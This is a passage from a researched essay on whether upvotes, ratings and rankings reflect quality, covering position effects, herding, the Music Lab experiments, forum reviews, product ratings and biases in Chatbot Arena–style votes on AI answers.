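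Even for rankings, Arrow showed only that every rule must break at least one of his conditions for some possible set of preferences, not that every rule goes wrong whenever people vote. Suppose readers disagree only about how long a post should be, and each likes posts less the further they are from a favourite length. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority comparisons among an odd number of such voters always produce a consistent ranking. The top post is the favourite of the median reader, the one with as many readers wanting something shorter as wanting something longer.

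Arrow's and May's theorems provide no evidence about whether votes identify good posts. Their conditions concern fairness to voters and options, and a fair method can still give the wrong answer most of the time. If most readers believe the familiar but false account of how a wing produces lift, majority rule will choose it while meeting all of May's conditions.

A method can also be unfair but usually right, as when the only vote goes to an expert who judges better than the whole committee, which makes her a dictator in Arrow's sense. How well a voting rule estimates a true order depends on what mistakes the voters make, and Arrow's and May's conditions don't restrict those mistakes.

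## How much of a score comes from position and earlier votes?

Theorems about voting rules take the votes as given, but on a ranked page, earlier votes influence later ones. A post with a small early lead moves up the page, where more people see it and some of them vote for it. These extra votes are the position effect. The site also shows each post's current score, and seeing it leads some people to vote as earlier voters did, which is called herding. Either effect can give two equally good posts very different scores.

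### How a small lead grows

Take two stories of average appeal that reach Hacker News in the same minute. A few minutes later A has 5 upvotes and B has 3, because a couple more people happened to look when A was at the top of the list of new stories. Suppose this puts A in tenth place and B in fortieth. With the share of upvotes that Social Protocols measured for each place, and 9 upvotes a minute across the whole site, the next hour might go like this:

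1. In the first half hour, A gets about 6.5 more upvotes and B about 1.1. A's lead grows from 2 votes to more than 7.
2. Those votes lift A to first place, while B stays in fortieth. In the second half hour, A gets about 27.5 upvotes and B another 1.1.
3. After an hour A has 39 upvotes and B has 5, although readers who saw them liked them equally.

Readers in this example ignored the score. If A's higher score also made each reader 20% more likely to upvote it, A would gain about 41 votes in the hour instead of 34.

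Two things slow the feedback between position and votes. News sites lower every story's rank as it ages, and a high position brings a story more viewers without making each one more likely to upvote it. A story that few readers like therefore gains little from first place, and on a site with downvotes it can lose points there.

Where scores don't fade with age, as on a page of answers to a programming question, the first few votes can settle the order permanently. Suppose 30 per cent of voters upvote whichever of two answers is on top without comparing them. The other 70 per cent do compare them, and 40 per cent of those prefer the worse answer. The worse answer gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58 per cent of new votes if it starts on top, and the better answer gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72 per cent if it does, so whichever starts on top stays there.

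If only 10 per cent of voters upvote the top answer automatically, the worse answer gets 46 per cent of new votes even when it is ranked first, so the better one eventually overtakes it. But if half of voters do this, the top answer always gets at least half of the new votes, and further voting may never correct a wrong order. *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking* (2020) gives the same threshold of one half. In its simulations, the worse answer often ranked first even when both answers started with the same number of votes, and 20,000 further votes didn't change this.

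### What a place on the page is worth

Stoddard studied the position effect on Hacker News without running an experiment. A story enters the site's main ranking once its rank value passes a threshold. He looked only at stories that entered with exactly 3 upvotes and within 30 minutes of submission. These stories had nearly the same votes and ages, so their initial positions depended mostly on how strong the other stories happened to be at that moment.

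| Page on which the story first appeared | Median final score | Mean final score |
|---|---|---|
| First (places 1 to 30) | 35 | 57 |
| Second | 5 | 20 |
| Third | 4 | 4 |

After adjusting for the day and time of submission, Stoddard found that starting on the first page brought an average of 57 extra upvotes. He attributes this to few visitors ever opening the second page. His estimates of how often people look at each place fall steeply between places 30 and 31, where the first page of Hacker News ends, but fall smoothly on Reddit.

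In more recent Reddit data, Chan and colleagues found that activity on posts in the r/popular feed dropped sharply below position 80. Posts with twice as many votes in the previous ten minutes also had 161 per cent higher odds of still being in the top 50 two minutes later. These correlations could reflect a loop between position and votes, but a post that many people like would get more votes and stay up longer even if position made no difference. An experiment is needed to tell these explanations apart.

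### The Music Lab

Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran the best-known experiment, the Music Lab, to find out why hit songs are so much more successful than others and yet so hard to predict (*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, 2006). They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by bands they didn't know. Participants chose a song from its title and the band's name, rated it from one to five stars while listening, and could then download it.

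The website randomly assigned each visitor to one of two conditions. In the independent condition, visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. In the social influence condition, they also saw how many earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this condition into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero. This let them check whether the same songs became hits each time among similar audiences, which is impossible in a real market because it runs only once.

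In one of the two experiments, the songs appeared in a grid of 16 rows and 3 columns, in an order shuffled for each visitor. Popular songs had no better places than unpopular ones, so any difference between the conditions came from herding. In the other experiment, visitors in the social influence condition saw a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top, as on a site that ranks by votes, which added the position effect to herding.

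The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song has the same share of downloads and approaches 1 as one song takes nearly all of them. If three songs have 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the downloads, it is 0.33. They measured unpredictability by averaging the differences in each song's share of downloads between every pair of worlds. A song with 2, 6 and 10 per cent of downloads in three worlds would differ by about 5.3 percentage points on average.

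In both experiments, songs' success was more unequal in all eight social influence worlds than in the independent group, and it varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger when the songs appeared in a ranked column. A song's popularity in the independent group, which the researchers took as a measure of its quality, predicted its success on average. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could have almost any outcome.

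Salganik and colleagues thought that social influence would be stronger in real markets, which have advertising, critics and many more than 48 songs. Their design doesn't show how much of the increase in the ranked column came from position, because the layout also changed from a grid to a column. Hogg and Lerman later tried to separate the effects of position and social influence in an experiment with online stories. They found that position had twice the impact, according to Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021) in *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*.

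### Repeating the Music Lab

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts inverted the popularity chart of a similar music market, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular, and let 12,207 participants listen and download. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered. The false chart also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. So a distorted ranking hurts the audience, since some people try a few bad songs near the top and give up.

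Epstein and colleagues repeated the design with pictures. Between April and June 2020, 10,657 people used a website that displayed computer-generated hybrid animals, which visitors could "feed" by clicking on them. The researchers ran sixteen worlds. Half showed the earlier votes, and half displayed the animals in a ranked list rather than all together in a "cloud". Visible votes again produced a few big, unpredictable winners. They also made the worlds differ more in which kinds of animal they favoured. Copying within communities can therefore go together with variety between them, as when two subreddits on the same subject develop different tastes.

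However, Epstein and colleagues describe a study by Antenore and colleagues that found no sign of social influence when people in a supervised laboratory were offered only ten songs. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people with so few songs and plenty of time can try them all, so they don't need other people's choices as a shortcut.

Krumme and colleagues analyzed the original Music Lab data and found that download counts affected which songs people chose to hear, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. Votes on a feed are more exposed to herding because people often vote on an item without opening it, as Glenski and colleagues found on Reddit.

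### What one random vote does

The Music Lab measured song downloads rather than votes, on a website built for an experiment. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, tested herding on a working news site. The site's name is confidential, but Aral said it operated much like Reddit. Over five months, the researchers followed 101,281 comments. They gave some an artificial upvote and others an artificial downvote as soon as the comments appeared, then compared them with untreated comments.

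According to MIT News, the next person to see a comment given an extra upvote was 32 per cent more likely to upvote it too. These comments were 30 per cent more likely to end with a very high score, and their final scores were 25 per cent higher on average. The site listed comments by time and not by score, so the extra upvote didn't move them up the page, and the effect was herding without any effect of position.

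A downvote made no lasting difference on average. It attracted more downvotes, but also upvotes from people who seemed to think the comment had been treated unfairly, and the two cancelled out. Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab's designers, suggested that this asymmetry would be easier to explain if people on the site tended to be positive.

An extra vote could raise scores by changing people's opinions or by bringing out a different kind of voter. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a summary on his website, explains that the researchers could separate these effects because they saw the same users vote many times. Altered scores led more people to vote, but there was little evidence that they attracted mainly people inclined to upvote. The same groups of users cast a larger share of upvotes when they saw an altered score, so at least part of the effect came from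 changed opinions.

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit, where a vote also changes an item's position. Every two minutes from September 2013 to January 2014, their program picked the newest post and randomly upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone. It waited up to an hour before voting, recorded the post's score four days later and subtracted its own vote. The sample had 93,019 posts.

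The extra upvote raised the average final score by 11.02 per cent, and the downvote lowered it by 5.15 per cent. Upvoted posts were 7.9 per cent more likely than untreated ones to reach a score of 1,000 and 24.6 per cent more likely to reach 2,000. If 40 of every 10,000 untreated posts reached 2,000, for example, about 50 of every 10,000 upvoted ones would. The 24.6 per cent figure is less certain than the average effect because so few posts score that high. Half of all posts ended with a score of 2 or less regardless of treatment, and the treatment had the most effect among posts that did well.

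In a parallel experiment on 96,486 Reddit comments, the pattern was reversed. An extra upvote had no clear effect on the average score, while a downvote lowered it by 37.4 per cent. Muchnik and colleagues, by contrast, found that an upvote mattered and a downvote didn't. The sites' designs may explain the difference. On the confidential site, a downvoted comment kept its place, so people could still see it and correct the vote. Reddit displays only the top 200 comments of a thread by default, so one early downvote may be enough to hide a comment from people who would have corrected it. Glenski and Weninger think this is likely but can't confirm it, because they didn't record each comment's position.

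### When an extra vote does nothing

Two experiments published in 2026 found no herding. In *Good Question!*, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) studied 22,856 new questions on Stack Overflow between June and October 2022, upvoting some at random and comparing them with those they left alone. Untreated questions averaged 75 views over four weeks, and an upvote added about 12. It also raised the share of questions that received a new answer from 56 to 65 per cent. But other users cast no more votes on the upvoted questions than on the rest.

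The upvote thus increased exposure without setting off a chain of further votes. The experiment couldn't have detected a small chain, though. An untreated question gained only 0.07 votes on average in the four weeks, so an early lead had little chance to grow. A sixth more views at the same approval rate would add about 0.01 votes, less than the margin of error.

Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, ran experiments on new software packages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and mark projects they like with a star. They chose 100 of 622 new packages at random and asked acquaintances to star them. They also bought 50 stars for each of 25 of these packages. The typical package went from no stars to about 20, or to about 65 if it also received bought stars. Three months later they found no detectable effect on downloads. In another experiment they raised packages'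 displayed download counts from about 20 to about 100 and again found no detectable effect.

The added stars were too few to put a package on GitHub's page of trending projects, so they could have an effect only through herding. With 100 treated packages, the researchers could have missed a modest effect. They suggest that programmers have good reason to look past star counts, because programmers bear the consequences of installing bad software, can inspect the code, and in many cases know that stars are for sale. However, an earlier experiment by Hanson and Putler, which Glenski and Weninger cite, found that people were more likely to download software whose download counter the experimenters had raised the most.

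Herding seems weaker where people can check for themselves and have a reason to. That would fit the ten songs in the laboratory and the programmers on GitHub. It would partly fit Muchnik and colleagues' experiment, where comments on politics, business, and culture and society showed herding but those on economics and information technology didn't. Comments on "fun" stories showed none either, however, and it's hard to see what readers could have checked there. When the study came out, the economist Matthew Jackson asked whether a topic's subjectivity or its emotional content made the difference. These later experiments don't settle that question.

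Voters can often see who wrote an item, and *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) treats the author's reputation as a source of bias separate from position and earlier votes.

### Good links that failed the first time

If luck in the first hour matters, the same item should sometimes fail and sometimes succeed. Eric Gilbert's students at Georgia Tech complained that links they had posted on Reddit got little attention, then became popular when someone else posted them. Gilbert checked popular image posts on the site and found that 52 per cent of the images had been posted at least once by a different user before they succeeded, according to Nieman Lab's *On Reddit, good links rise to the top* (2013).

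Gilbert's figure implies an upper limit on how reliably Reddit recognised a popular image. If each posting of such an image succeeds with the same probability s, and people repost a share r of the failures, then the share of successes that come at the first attempt is 1 − (1 − s) × r, which is 48 per cent by that figure. If people reposted every failure, s would be 48 per cent. If they reposted only 60 per cent of failures, s would be about 13 per cent. So an image capable of becoming popular had at most about a one in two chance of doing so on each attempt, and perhaps much less.

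The calculation assumes that only luck changed between attempts. Gilbert suggested that the later poster might have chosen a better time of day, subreddit or title. He doubted that titles explained much, since most of the new titles shared more than half their words with the old ones. Erik Martin, then Reddit's general manager, replied that the site exists for its readers, not the people who submit links, so it's no great loss if something catches on only at the third attempt. He also said that "the truly remarkable stuff doesn't have a problem", which is close to what the Music Lab found about the best songs.

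Another figure of 52 per cent, which measures something different, sometimes appears beside Gilbert's. Olson (2015), in *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored*, counted every post submitted to Reddit in August 2014, good or bad, and found that about 52 per cent ended with a score of 1 or less. A post with no votes has a score of 1. Olson counted all of these posts as ignored, although some had received downvotes.

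Reposting partly corrects for the effects of position and early votes. Stoddard looked at 61,110 YouTube videos posted to the r/videos subreddit in 2012. Videos with more than a million views on YouTube were posted there 3.6 times on average, compared with 1.5 times for all videos. Among the videos that eventually did well on the subreddit, 76 per cent of those with under a million YouTube views succeeded at the first attempt, but only 59 per cent of the more viewed ones did. Stoddard suspects that this is because the less viewed videos got fewer attempts, and that more of them would have succeeded if people had kept reposting them. Reposting therefore mainly helps things that are already popular elsewhere, while a good essay by an unknown author usually gets one chance.

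### Stoddard's estimate of what survives

The experiments show that position and herding distort scores, but not how much of the original signal is left. Measuring that requires an estimate of what people would prefer if every item had equal exposure. Stoddard estimated this from the votes themselves.

His method depends on seeing the same article in several places. Say an article gets 12 votes in ten minutes while it's in fifth place and 6 while it's in twentieth. Another article gets 6 votes in fifth place and 3 in twentieth. Both did twice as well in fifth place, so that place is worth twice as many views. The first article got twice as many votes as the other in each place, so readers like it twice as much. With thousands of articles moving up and down, a statistical model can estimate the value of every place and the appeal of every article together. Stoddard recorded the places and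 votes of articles on Hacker News and several subreddits every ten minutes for about two weeks in 2014, and fitted

expected votes in ten minutes = e^(p + q + a × age + b × log(score))

Here p stands for the article's position and q for its quality. The third term accounts for fading interest and the last for herding. The model is a Poisson regression, the standard choice for counts. Setting p to the same value for every article and dropping the terms for fading interest and herding gives the votes each article would get at equal exposure. Later methods, including the one in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025), try to separate quality from these other effects using different statistics.

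Stoddard tested the model on the Music Lab, where the right answer is known. He fitted it to the eight worlds with visible download counts and used it to predict downloads in the world without them. The predictions were close, apart from being too low by a constant factor. His rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.80 between score and quality come from this model. A rank correlation is 1 when two orders agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Mediocre articles seldom became some of the most popular, and very good ones seldom ended near the bottom. The published version, *Popularity Dynamics and Intrinsic Quality in Reddit and Hacker News*, calls popularity "a relatively strong reflection of intrinsic quality" in its abstract.

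Four features of the study make this sound better than it is, or at least less certain.

- It covers only items that got some attention. Users submitted about 5,000 articles to Hacker News in that time, and only 1,500 entered the main ranking. The median article in the Hacker News data had 21 votes, and none had fewer than 3. Anything like Gilbert's ignored images is missing.
- The same votes produce both the score and the estimate of quality. An article that gets a lucky burst of votes will have a higher score and also a higher estimated quality, which pushes the correlation up.
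- For r/news and r/pics, Stoddard had to leave out the herding term, because with it the model implied that places 200 to 300 got more views than the top 50. In those two subreddits the estimates of quality may include some herding.
- The observations he discarded to keep to a single audience came from the top few places of each subreddit, where the position effect is largest.

### A direct test with pairs of images

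*GuessTheKarma*, which Stoddard co-authored, used new judgements instead of the model. In early 2017 the game showed players two images from the same subreddit, with titles but no scores. Players said which one they preferred and guessed which had scored higher on Reddit. The preferences were the data, and the guessing was there to make the task a game. Over about a week, 2,660 players gave 20,674 judgements on 400 pairs from eight subreddits, about 50 for each pair.

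Most players preferred the image with the higher Reddit score in 68.0 per cent of pairs (± 4.6), compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. When an image from the top 5 per cent of its subreddit was paired with one from the bottom half, most players preferred the top one nearly 90 per cent of the time. Among images in the top quarter, differences in score were not useful for predicting which one people liked more.

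Across eight subreddits with 36,000 to 18.4 million subscribers, the scores did worse in the larger ones. The researchers' explanation is that a post in a large subreddit has more competing posts to push it out of sight and is more likely to reach Reddit's front page, where herding may be stronger. With only eight subreddits, this is weak evidence.

The researchers conclude that scores predict people's preferences relatively poorly, whereas Stoddard had concluded that the relationship was surprisingly strong. They explain the difference by noting that Stoddard had no data on people's true preferences to check his estimates against, so it isn't clear how well his model had to fit before one could trust it.

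### Why the two studies disagree less than they seem to

Much of the disagreement comes from reporting results in different units. A correlation of 0.63 sounds strong, while ordering 68 per cent of pairs correctly sounds weak. If estimated quality and score both follow bell curves after suitable rescaling, each of Stoddard's correlations converts into the chance that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen items is also the better one.

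| | Rank correlation between score and estimated quality | Pairs in which the higher-scored item is also better |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker News | 0.80 | 80% |
| r/todayilearned | 0.75 | 78% |
| r/pics and r/videos | 0.63 | 72% |
| r/news | 0.59 | 71% |
| Music Lab | 0.57 | 70% |
| r/worldnews | 0.54 | 69% |
| *GuessTheKarma*, all pairs | – | 68% |

For r/pics, the only subreddit in both studies, Stoddard's result is equivalent to about 72 per cent. Two differences in method could easily explain the remaining gap.

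*GuessTheKarma* used harder pairs. The researchers dropped pairs of two low-scoring images because test players found them unfair, and every remaining pair had at least one image from the top quarter of its subreddit. Close scores are less informative, and most pairs were less than 20 percentile points apart, whereas two images picked at random would be 33 points apart on average.

The majority of 50 players is also an imperfect measure of what the public prefers. If 52 per cent of all players preferred one image, a sample of 50 would favour the other about a third of the time. Close calls were common, since only a tenth of the pairs produced strong agreement, meaning a split of at least roughly 80 to 20. The Reddit score matched the players' preference about 75 per cent of the time for pairs on which they mostly agreed, and about 60 per cent of the time for pairs on which they were divided.

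Other choices had the opposite effect. When an image had been posted several times under the same title, the researchers used its highest score, so an image that failed once and succeeded later counted as a success, which hides the kind of failure Gilbert found. They also had few pairs with very different scores, which makes the figure of nearly 90 per cent less certain than the 68 per cent. Players came largely from a subreddit about web games and judged images months or years after the original vote, so some of the mismatch may reflect a different audience rather than a distorted vote.

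Both studies support using a score to separate the top of a subreddit from the bottom, but neither supports reading much into the order of the posts at the top. This partly supports the LessWrong member who saw little difference between highly and moderately upvoted comments on Reddit, and it matches what the Music Lab found with songs. Gilbert's result shows that scores still miss good posts. Most ignored images would probably have appealed to few people, as the 90 per cent suggests, but there are so many ignored posts that many good ones can be among them.

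Both studies compare scores with what people prefer when items get equal exposure, so their results show how well scores recover what people like. This standard suits the images in *GuessTheKarma*, most of which were meant to be pretty, cute or funny. If the same standard were applied to a question with a right answer, such as how a wing produces lift, a high score for a popular mistake would count as a correct prediction.

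## How closely do scores match experts, later verdicts and checkable answers?

A score can accurately reflect what readers prefer and still be a bad guide to which answer is right or which essay people will value in five years. Several studies have compared votes or ratings with the community's later verdict, expert judgement, or known correct answers. The agreement is usually better than chance, but sometimes only slightly.

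### The same forum votes again a year later

LessWrong members judged the forum's 2018 posts a second time about a year after the last of them appeared. According to *2018 Review*, the announcement of the results, 59 of the 430 eligible members voted on 75 posts that other members had nominated. Each voter had 500 points, and a vote of strength 10 used about four times as many points as a vote of strength 5. One member used 465 points to give a single post a vote of −30.

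A commenter then compared the review totals with karma and found a correlation of 0.355, or 0.425 without one post that voters had heavily downvoted because of its author. If both measures follow bell curves, the post with more karma also did better in the review in about 62 per cent of pairs, or 64 per cent without the outlier. That is slightly lower than in *GuessTheKarma*, where Reddit scores matched players' preferences 68 per cent of the time.

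Some features of the review make karma look better than it is. As another commenter pointed out, posts with high karma stay on the front page longer, so voters had mostly read those posts. Like karma, a post's review total tended to rise with each extra reader, because positive votes outnumbered negative ones by 4.8 to 1. The voters also came from the same community that had awarded the karma, so any taste its members shared raised the agreement between karma and the review.

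Other features of the review make karma look worse. The ballot contained only nominated posts, so most of the weak posts of 2018 were missing, and scores are better at separating good posts from bad ones than at ordering the good ones. The review was also noisy, which lowers its correlation with karma. The median post had 17 votes, and the organisers estimated that two or three people voting differently could move a post about ten places. For the first half of the voting period the ballot listed the posts in a fixed order, and 15 to 30 per cent more people voted on those near the top. If a repeat with new voters correlated with the original review at 0.7, a true correlation of 0.5 with karma would appear as 0.5 × √0.7, or about 0.42.

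Karma and review votes rose together up to about 150 karma, but above that the relationship was unclear. One member took this as weak evidence of herding or position effects among the most popular posts. Another suggested that the voting rules were a cause, because until June 2018 members had to cast every vote at full strength.

The result also depended on who voted. Members of the Alignment Forum, a sister site for AI safety research, ranked one technical post in the top ten of the whole review, but voters as a whole did not rank it in the top ten even among posts on AI.

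The EA Forum held a similar Decade Review, in which any user could give posts between −9 and +9. *Karma Police*, an essay written about six months later, compared the review's top 150 posts with the forum's top 371 by karma, which the forum had adjusted for its smaller membership in earlier years. The two rankings correlate at 0.47. But more than half of the 150 posts were not on the karma list, and the essay gave each of these a karma rank of 1,000. A post that would have come 372nd therefore counts the same as one that would have come 3,000th, and the 0.47 mostly reflects whether a post made the list.

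The simple count is more informative. Fewer than 75 of the 150 posts that members later valued most in a review were among the 371 with the most karma. The essay's author called this a passing grade. The comparison can only show what karma missed, because it leaves out high-karma posts that the review ranked below 150th. The author also thought the review probably undervalued posts that helped a small group a great deal, a fault karma shares.

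Neither review provides much evidence about posts that almost nobody saw. Members can't reconsider a post they never read, so a good post that failed in its first hour usually fails in the review too. To find such posts, people would have to read a random sample of everything submitted, including posts the site had ranked low.

### Star ratings and product tests

Ratings of many consumer goods can be checked against laboratory tests. In *Navigating by the Stars*, De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016) compared average Amazon ratings with test results from the magazine Consumer Reports for 1,272 products in 120 categories, including car seats, bike helmets, smoke alarms and blood pressure monitors. According to CU Boulder's *Consumers' trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study* (2016), the higher-rated of two products also tested better only 57 per cent of the time,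 compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

Ratings didn't predict resale value either, although reliable products tend to hold their price. When two products had the same objective quality, buyers tended to rate the more expensive or premium-brand one higher, so the ratings partly reflected price and reputation.

A star rating is an average, so it doesn't grow with the number of buyers the way a score grows with exposure. The poor match must have other causes. One is that most buyers own a single car seat and never see it in a crash. They can report that the fabric is soft and the buckle sticks, but they would have to test several seats under the same conditions to learn which is safest.

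Another cause of the mismatch is that many products have few ratings, so their order is partly luck, as it is for papers scored by only a few reviewers. More ratings would remove the luck but not the preference for expensive brands.

Winer and Fader (2016), in *Objective vs. Online Ratings*, replied that the low correlation was to be expected because of unresolved statistical issues, differences among buyers and in how they use ratings, and changes in ratings over time. They also questioned whether the low correlation matters. Their point is good for products that people buy partly for comfort or looks, which a laboratory may not measure, but weaker for smoke alarms, since nearly everyone wants the same thing from one.

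### Crowdfunded plays

Crowds did much better in a study of theatre projects. In *Wisdom or Madness?*, Mollick and Nanda (2016) compared the public's decisions on the largest crowdfunding site, where people pledge money to projects they like, with the judgement of a panel of national experts. They chose theatre because they expected the two groups to disagree there, but found significant agreement. When the groups differed, the crowd was usually willing to fund a project that the experts might have rejected. Projects that only the crowd favoured turned out no worse than those both groups favoured.

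The study could follow up only plays that somebody had funded. A play that the experts liked and the crowd did not may never have been staged, so the results show that the crowd's extra choices were sound, but not how many good plays the crowd overlooked.

Pledging also differs from upvoting in ways that should improve the crowd's judgement. Backers spend their own money, and many of them will be in the audience, so whether they like a play is a large part of whether it succeeds. A project also needs only enough backers to fund it, not a majority. In Muller's example, by contrast, a large jury of reviewers nearly always rejects a revolutionary paper because most reviewers lean against it.

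### Explanations tested on students

The Music Lab experiments measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who couldn't see earlier downloads. In *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems*, Celis, Krafft and Kobe (2016) argued that there is no reason to treat votes cast without seeing earlier ones as a truer measure of quality than votes cast after seeing them. They instead judged an explanation by how much students learn from it, a standard that doesn't depend on votes.

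They built two short online courses, one on programming and one on styles of painting, and recruited 1,211 paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. For each course the experiment had three steps:

1. Ten people answered the questions in five lessons and explained their answers. A programming question asked what a few lines of code would print, and an art question asked whether a painting was, for example, photorealist or realist.
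2. Four groups of 25 people upvoted the explanations they thought were good. Three groups saw the upvotes so far, with the most upvoted explanations on top. The fourth saw no upvotes and a random order.
3. About 100 new people per group took a test after reading only the two explanations with the most upvotes in that group. For comparison, others read two random explanations, or the two that the researchers had graded highest.

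Students who read the choices of the groups with visible votes reported learning more than any other students, including those who read the experts' choices. Their test scores were also the highest on average, but most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. In the art course, however, they scored significantly better than students who read the experts' choices.

Three professors who had no part in the design also graded every explanation. They preferred the researchers' choices to those of the visible-vote groups. They also graded the hidden-vote group's choices slightly higher than the visible-vote groups', though not significantly. So the professors' grades conflicted with the students' own reports. Celis and colleagues suggest that the researchers graded each explanation separately, and that the best two may not have made the best pair, because two excellent explanations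 teach less if they make the same point.

The evidence for visible votes is weaker than the large number of students suggests. Students' ratings of how much they knew afterwards correlated with their test scores at only 0.31, so self-reported learning is a rough measure of learning. Each course also had only one group with hidden votes. A hundred students are enough to measure accurately how well the two explanations that group chose for each lesson worked, but another 25 voters might have chosen different ones. When Celis and colleagues used a stricter test to correct for their many comparisons, visible votes still beat hidden ones on self-reported learning but no longer beat the experts.

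The experiment does show that visible votes don't always do noticeable harm when readers can see nearly all the candidates. A good explanation with poor early votes still has a chance when only ten are on the screen, but on a news site with thousands of submissions, readers may never look at a good submission again after a similar start.

### Experience and votes on Stack Overflow

If votes on Stack Overflow track skill, people who have answered many questions on a subject should get more votes for their next answer on it. Feng, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Using digital traces to analyze software work*, tested this with posts from 2008 to 2023. They sorted the site's questions into 237 programming skills and counted each person's answers on each skill in the previous two calendar years. They looked only at the first answer to each question, because later answerers can see the existing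 answers and decide whether to add to them.

A 10 per cent increase in past answers was associated with 0.14 per cent more upvotes and a 0.1 percentage point higher chance of having the top answer. People choose questions they feel able to answer, which hides some of the difference between experts and beginners. Feng and colleagues corrected for this using the daily rhythm of activity on the site, which raised the estimates to 0.9 per cent and 0.6 percentage points, with wide margins of error. By the corrected estimates, someone with ten times as many past answers would get roughly a quarter more upvotes and be about 15 percentage points more likely to have the top answer, compared with gains of about 3 per cent and 2 points before the correction.

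So votes favour experienced writers, by an amount that is tiny or considerable depending on the correction. But experience doesn't guarantee correctness, since a person may have written hundreds of answers in an outdated style. Voters can also see the writer's name, so some of the extra votes may go to a familiar author rather than to a better answer.

### Votes without names, places or totals

Even a perfect correction for exposure would leave any bias in readers' taste. Sites like Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) make that bias visible. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two AI models chosen by the site, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site names the models only after the vote, and the visitor doesn't see how others judged the answers, so reputation, herding and list position have no influence on the vote. *The Value of Personalization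 in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) notes that voting is voluntary, however, so the results still reflect the taste of people who choose to use the site and vote.

Sites of this kind turn the votes into ratings with a formula in which only the difference between two ratings matters:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A model rated 1,100 should beat one rated 1,000 in 64 per cent of votes, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

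Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. Position made no difference, since the answer in one of the two places won 49.9 per cent of the time. They then added measures of formatting, length and language to the rating formula, to compare answers while allowing for which model wrote them, and found that presentation did make a difference. An answer's odds of winning were 11 per cent higher if it was one standard deviation ahead of its rival in use of bold text, 8 per cent higher for length and 17 per cent higher for varied vocabulary.

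These effects are small in a single vote. An answer ahead on all three measures would win an otherwise even contest about 58 per cent of the time. But a ranking combines thousands of votes, which averages out random variation and leaves any shared preference in place. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the ranking for all the measures together, 36 of the 116 models moved by ten places or more. Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd place to 24th.

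It's hard to say whether the adjusted ranking is better, because a longer answer may be more complete and bold text may help a reader find the main point. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with other tests of the models and found no evidence that the adjusted one measures ability better, so they recommend publishing the two side by side. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues more broadly that such votes reward answers that seem helpful and are only a weak check on whether those answers are true.

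Stricter voting rules may reduce the effect of answer length on votes. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of how well AI models handle social situations, judges followed detailed criteria and had to give a reason for every choice. The longer answer won only 51 per cent of the time. But half of the pairs differed by about three tokens (words or parts of words) or fewer, so the judges had little extra length to reward in those pairs.

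Some competitors can also have an advantage even when names are hidden. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites research by Singh and colleagues, who found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best result. This raises the published rating even if the versions are equally good. If chance gives each version's rating a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of ten identical versions will be about 15 points too high on average.

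Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested whether voters' standards on the same website change over time. They used 1,260,967 votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that people judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed the same in 2024.

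Voters had evidently raised their standard for an acceptable answer without changing their minds about which answer was better. The standard rose among people who voted repeatedly over at least a month, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than newcomers in 2023. Chen and colleagues could identify voters only by network address, so a "repeat voter" may sometimes be several people. They had labels for each question's subject and difficulty but not the questions, so some of the change could be due to questions getting harder in ways the labels missed.

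Over the same period, the models on the site improved greatly. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78 per cent against a typical one from May 2023, counting wins and ties. But the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site went from 19.4 per cent at the start to 20.6 per cent at the end, so it did not reflect the improvement.

An upvote is like a judgment that an answer is good enough, and the standard for "good enough" can change. If a forum's readers grow pickier as its posts improve, a post from this year with 60 points may be better than one from three years ago with 80, even if equally many people saw both. Asking readers which of two posts is better reduces this problem.

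### Papers, proofs, stories and jokes

Most of these studies look at only one kind of item, which makes it hard to tell whether the type of content or the method explains the differences in their results. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, applied one method to seven fields: mathematics, programming, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. Their data include 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements, in which gatekeepers accepted or rejected texts, experts picked them from a pool, or communities voted on them.

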